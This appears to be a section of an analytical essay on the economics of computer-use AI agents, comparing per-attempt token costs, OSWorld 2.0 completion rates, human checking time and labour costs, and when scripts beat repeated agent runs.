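Agents tend to fail on the same tasks every time. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 short computer tasks. The model completed 42 tasks in all five runs and six in none. A single attempt completed 87.2% of the tasks on average, and a second attempt raised this only to 88.0%. Independent attempts would have raised it to 98.4%. After a failure, the employer usually does better to give the task to a person than to run the agent again.

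### Errors that nobody notices

So far the condition assumes that the check catches every failure. Let u be the probability that a wrong result gets through, and D the damage it does on top of the cost of redoing the task. The condition becomes

C + R + u × D < p × H

*Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token* (Solovey, 2026) shows how large the extra term can be, using results from a test in which agents handle requests from airline customers. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 64% of the tasks and broke the airline's policy in 4%, while GPT-5.5 completed 58% and broke it in 9%. Solovey assumes that an attempt costs 30 cents with Opus and 22 cents with GPT-5.5, and that each violation costs $25 to fix. A correct task then costs $1.47 with Opus, including $1.00 for violations, and $2.63 with GPT-5.5, including $2.25 for violations.

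The costs are invented, but at those token costs Opus stays cheaper as long as fixing a violation costs more than about $1.80.

### Cost and completion on OSWorld 2.0

The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* include an expense claim much harder than the example above. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and copy the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting anything.

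Nearly 70% of the tasks take a skilled person more than an hour. When the agent stops, the benchmark compares the final state of the files, websites and programs with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. The partial score is the share of checkpoints the agent met. Full completion, which Epoch AI uses in its results chart, requires all of them. The full completion rate is also the one to use in the break-even condition, because a claim with the wrong amount is wrong even if every other field is right.

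At an assumed labour cost of $40 an hour, including taxes and benefits, the median task of 1.6 hours costs $64 when a person does it. The table below applies the condition to published results. The first four rows are from the benchmark's own tests in June 2026, and the fifth is from Yang and colleagues, whose StateAct harness works mainly on files instead of the screen. The rest are from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Hybrid Computer Use*, compares published results with those of their own harness, which lets the model choose between code, the screen and the accessibility data that programs supply to screen readers.

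| Model and harness | Cost per attempt | Full completion | Value of an attempt | Left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $13.18 | −$59.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | $11.65 | −$21.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $8.32 | −$17.18 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $2.94 | $0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with StateAct | $7.80 | 26.9% | $17.22 | $9.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $13.94 | 27.3% | $17.50 | $3.56 |
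| Claude Opus 5 | $28.43 | 31.4% | $20.12 | −$8.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Hybrid Computer Use | $22.67 | 35.2% | $22.52 | −$0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra with Hybrid Computer Use | $10.03 | 32.4% | $20.74 | $10.71 |

In the benchmark's own harness, an attempt by Opus 4.8 is worth $13 and costs $72. Poor caching may have inflated that cost, but the attempt would still lose money at a fifth of the price. MiniMax M3 is cheap enough to come out 54 cents ahead, but that would pay for less than a minute of checking, and the checker would have to find the one result in about 20 that is correct.

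StateAct leaves $9.42, enough for about 14 minutes of checking, and GPT-6 Astra leaves enough for about 16 minutes. These figures are imprecise because the benchmark has only 108 tasks. StateAct's true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 35%, which would leave between 6 and 22 minutes. The later rows also use an August release of the benchmark with some changes to the tasks and grading, so a difference of a few points from the June results means little.

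Most of the improvement with GPT-6 Astra came from the model. In another harness with the same three kinds of interface, Astra completed 31.5% of the tasks for $10.05, about one task fewer for the same money.

Some reported completion rates are higher. Snorkel AI, a data company, lists Opus 5 twice on its leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*, at 44.3% and 31.4%, both at maximum effort, and doesn't explain the difference. Neither percentage is a whole number of tasks out of 108, so the runs probably left out some tasks or averaged several attempts. Wang and colleagues use the lower one as the official result. At 44.3%, an attempt would be worth $28.37. If it cost $28.43, as in the lower-scoring run, no money would be left for checking the work, even at this higher completion rate.

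Steel.dev, a site that compiles benchmark results, lists a score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that run. The site also lists an agent from the company Simular that completed 28.3% of tasks at $15.70 per task, a price that leaves less than four minutes for checking.

Opus 5.5 may have moved Anthropic's models past break-even. Anthropic estimates that it costs 40% less than Opus 5. If that held for these tasks, and Opus 5.5 completed as many of them, the $22.67 attempt would cost $13.60 and leave about 13 minutes.

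An employer can also save money by stopping an agent early. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists a total cost of $1,880 for GPT-5.5 with a limit of 150 steps per task, or about $17 per task. The model completed 13% of the tasks with that limit and the same share with 500 steps, which cost $25.50 per task. The best limit depends on the model, however, as Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks with 500 steps but only 4.6% with 150.

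### What the check has to find

Fourteen minutes allows about half a minute for each checkpoint, and many of the errors are hard to see. Yang and colleagues examined the 79 tasks that StateAct did not fully complete and found that the main cause in 38 of them was a wrong value or a misread instruction. A wrong total in a spreadsheet doesn't stand out, so the checker may have to add up the receipts again, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

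Checking results with software would be much cheaper, but an employer who relied on StateAct's checker alone would accept a flawed result on 63% of all tasks. With no spending on human checks, the $9.42 would cover average damage of up to $15 per flawed result. Some flaws would be harmless, since missing a single checkpoint counts as a failure, but sending a supplier the wrong payment could cost much more than $15.

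Human checkers also miss some failures. If a person misses one in ten, and each missed failure does $100 of damage, the damage averages $7.31 per task. That leaves $2.11 of the $9.42 for the check, which pays for about three minutes of the person's time.

However, the break-even condition assigns no value to a failed attempt, which understates its worth if the employee can use part of it. StateAct's partial score was 61.6%, so its failed attempts still met almost half of their checkpoints on average. If each attempt saved the employee a share of her time equal to its partial score, the average attempt would be worth $39 instead of $17. The true value is probably well below $39, because she would first have to find out which parts were right, and the missing checkpoints may be the ones that take longest. Even with this generous assumption, an attempt by Opus 4.8 in the benchmark's own harness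 would be worth $35, less than half its cost.

An employer can measure the undetected error rate on its own work by having a person grade a sample of the results that passed the automatic checks, as Solovey recommends. If 60 randomly chosen results contain no errors, the employer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the approved results are wrong. Grading a sample costs little for a task that recurs thousands of times, but for one that comes up twice a year, someone has to check every result.

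### If token prices fall or rise

The next table shows how many minutes of checking the employer could afford at different token prices. The 2.2-fold price rise would increase OpenAI's 2025 margin from 33% to 70% if serving costs stayed the same.

| Token prices | Opus 4.8, benchmark's harness | Opus 4.8 with StateAct | GPT-6 Astra with Hybrid Computer Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times as high | none | none | none |
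| As in the tests | none | 14 | 16 |
| A quarter as high | none | 23 | 27 |
| Free | 20 | 26 | 31 |

At 2.2 times the price, a StateAct attempt would cost $17.16, about as much as the $17.22 it is worth, so the pessimists' forecast would be enough to make this agent uneconomic. At a quarter of the price, Opus 4.8 in the benchmark's harness would still be uneconomic, because an attempt would cost $18 and be worth $13.

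With free tokens, the condition becomes R < p × H. For StateAct, the check must take less than 26 minutes, which is 26.9% of the 96 minutes the employee would need. Lower token prices cannot raise that limit further, but a more reliable agent can, and it may also need less checking. If StateAct completed twice as many tasks at the same token price, the limit would be 40 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for the current agent with free tokens.

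If the employee and the checker are paid at the same rate, halving their pay has the same effect on an agent's economic viability as doubling the price of tokens. With StateAct, tokens alone cost more than an attempt is worth when labour costs less than about $18 an hour. With Opus 4.8 in the benchmark's harness, that threshold is $220 an hour.

This makes it harder for agents to compete with cheap outsourced labour. If a company can send such tasks to clerks abroad for $10 an hour and get the same quality, each task costs $16 instead of $64. A StateAct attempt is then worth $4.30, less than its $7.80 token bill. If token prices fell to a quarter, the company could again afford 14 minutes of checking per attempt at the clerks' rate. The agent would still be faster than a clerk. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took about 15 minutes per task on a selection of 52 *OSWorld 2.0*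 tasks.

### Longer tasks and shorter ones

All of these calculations overstate the agent's value, because they value each success at the median human time of 1.6 hours, while agents succeed more often on shorter tasks. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longest. If the tasks that StateAct completed would have taken a person an hour on average, an attempt would be worth $10.76, and the allowance for checking would fall from 14 minutes to about four.

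Giving the agent only the shorter tasks would reduce the value of each completed task. A 45-minute task costs the employer $30 in wages, so a 24% chance of completing it is worth $7.20. To break even, an attempt would have to cost no more than that, which is less than a third of the $25.50 average for GPT-5.5.

Agents are far more reliable on tasks that take only a few minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for the revised version of the first OSWorld benchmark. In August, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Opus 5 scored 83.4%, while an agent from Intelligence Indeed that can also write code scored 90.2%. People completed 72.4% of the tasks in the original benchmark and took a median of 112 seconds per task, which costs $1.24 at $40 an hour.

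Aggarwal and colleagues measured cost on a selection of 50 such tasks. Their scores include some partial credit. For GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the full-completion rate was about four points below the score, so the seconds in the last column are slightly too favorable to the model.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Seconds left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | $0.11 | 93 |
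| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | $0.53 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | $0.39 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 81.6% | $0.03 | 89 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, highest | 79.6% | $1.69 | none |

The price of tokens hardly matters for the cheapest of these models. If the cost of Gemini 3.8 Flash doubled, as its list price will in January, the employer could still pay for 83 seconds of checking, down from 93. A glance at the screen may be enough to confirm that the agent renamed a file or changed a setting. If the employer doesn't normally check an employee's work on such tasks, an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the employee may not need checking either.

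With a badly chosen model or setting, an agent can still cost more than a person on a short task. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at a very high effort setting cost $2.52 per task on the first OSWorld benchmark with their harness and $5.65 with another, compared with $1.24 for a person.

The benchmarks also leave out the time a person spends instructing the agent, which can be a large share of a short task. If an employee takes 30 seconds to describe a two-minute job, she has used a quarter of the time the agent could save her. The agent makes more sense for recurring jobs, because one set of instructions can be reused hundreds of times.

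### When a more expensive model costs less

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a PitchBook analysis, argues that expensive models can be the cheapest way to get work done. He considers a task that uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt, and charges $17 for each failure, or about ten minutes of an operator's time. The average cost of a completed task is then

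(C + $17 × (1 − p)) / p

An attempt costs 60 cents with Claude Opus 4.8 and about 13 cents with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Rolfes assumes that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%. A completed task then costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark, although Muse Spark's tokens are much cheaper.

The success rates are assumptions, and the conclusion depends on the gap between them. Rolfes calculates that Muse Spark would match Opus if it succeeded 87.6% of the time. The $17 cost of a failure matters less, because Opus is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $2.24 with the 15-point gap, or more than $7.93 with a five-point gap.

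The formula also leaves out the cost of checking the successful attempts, although someone has to check every result to find the failures. If a check takes two minutes at the same hourly rate as the ten-minute repair, it adds $3.40 to the cost of each attempt. A completed task then costs $6.33 with Opus and $10.37 with Muse Spark, so Opus is still cheaper, though by a smaller ratio than before.

For short computer tasks, the measurements by Aggarwal and colleagues support Rolfes on this pair of companies more strongly than his own assumptions do. Opus 5, which had the same list prices as Opus 4.8, cost 39 cents per attempt at low effort. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.18 at its lowest effort setting and $1.69 at its highest, where it took about 146 actions per task, while Opus took 24. Rolfes assumed that both models would use the same number of tokens, but Muse Spark cost more per attempt despite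 its lower token price, even before counting its failures.

Other models' results in the same tests contradict Rolfes. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort scored 91.6% for 11 cents, the same score GPT-6 Astra reached at its highest effort setting for 71 cents. Rolfes wrote that his analysis would change if independent tests showed cheap models within two points of expensive ones, and Gemini meets that condition on these tasks.

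The extra cost is easier to justify on long tasks. On the 52 tasks from *OSWorld 2.0*, Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort had a partial score of 59.9% at $2.92 per task, and Astra at high effort had one of 75.0% at $7.39. If full completion differed by the same 15 points, Astra's advantage would be worth $9.66 on a $64 task, about twice the extra $4.47 in tokens. A high partial score does not always mean a finished task, so the employer would need both models' full completion rates before choosing.

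### Turning a repeated task into a script

An agent that files the same kind of claim every day works out the same clicks again each time, and the employer pays for that reasoning every time. A script avoids this cost, but someone has to build it first. It pays for itself after

number of runs = cost of building the script / saving per run

Suppose a programmer builds a script for $1,600 to replace an agent that costs $1 in tokens per claim. If the script costs almost nothing to run, it pays for itself after 1,600 claims. If token prices fall by three quarters, the script needs 6,400 claims to break even. Cheaper tokens therefore make agents economical for some jobs that would once have justified a script, as well as for jobs that people do.

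Agents can also build the scripts. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 5 rewrites the record of one agent's run as a program. It replaces screen coordinates with descriptions of the buttons and fields, so the program can still find them if they move. It also makes the program look up values such as dates and amounts each time, instead of copying them from the first run. On *OSWorld 2.0*, building a program cost an average of $8.20 per task in model calls.

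Opus 5 cost $28.43 per attempt on the same benchmark in an ordinary harness. If the program works and costs little to run, it could pay for itself the first time the employer reuses it. A fall in token prices would have little effect on this, because the program and the agent's runs would become cheaper by the same proportion.

The conversion can also fail. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) tested it on seven kinds of simple task, such as adding a contact or saving a small table in a spreadsheet. On the spreadsheet task, the model Qwen3.8 Flash used all its allowed repairs without producing a program that passed the check. The employer has to include the cost of such failures and of repairing programs when a website changes.

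A script can also reduce the cost of checking, which cheaper tokens cannot do. Someone has to check every claim an agent handles, because the agent may make a different mistake on each one. A script follows the same steps every time, so once it has handled a varied set of claims correctly, the employer can check a sample and look closely only at unusual cases.
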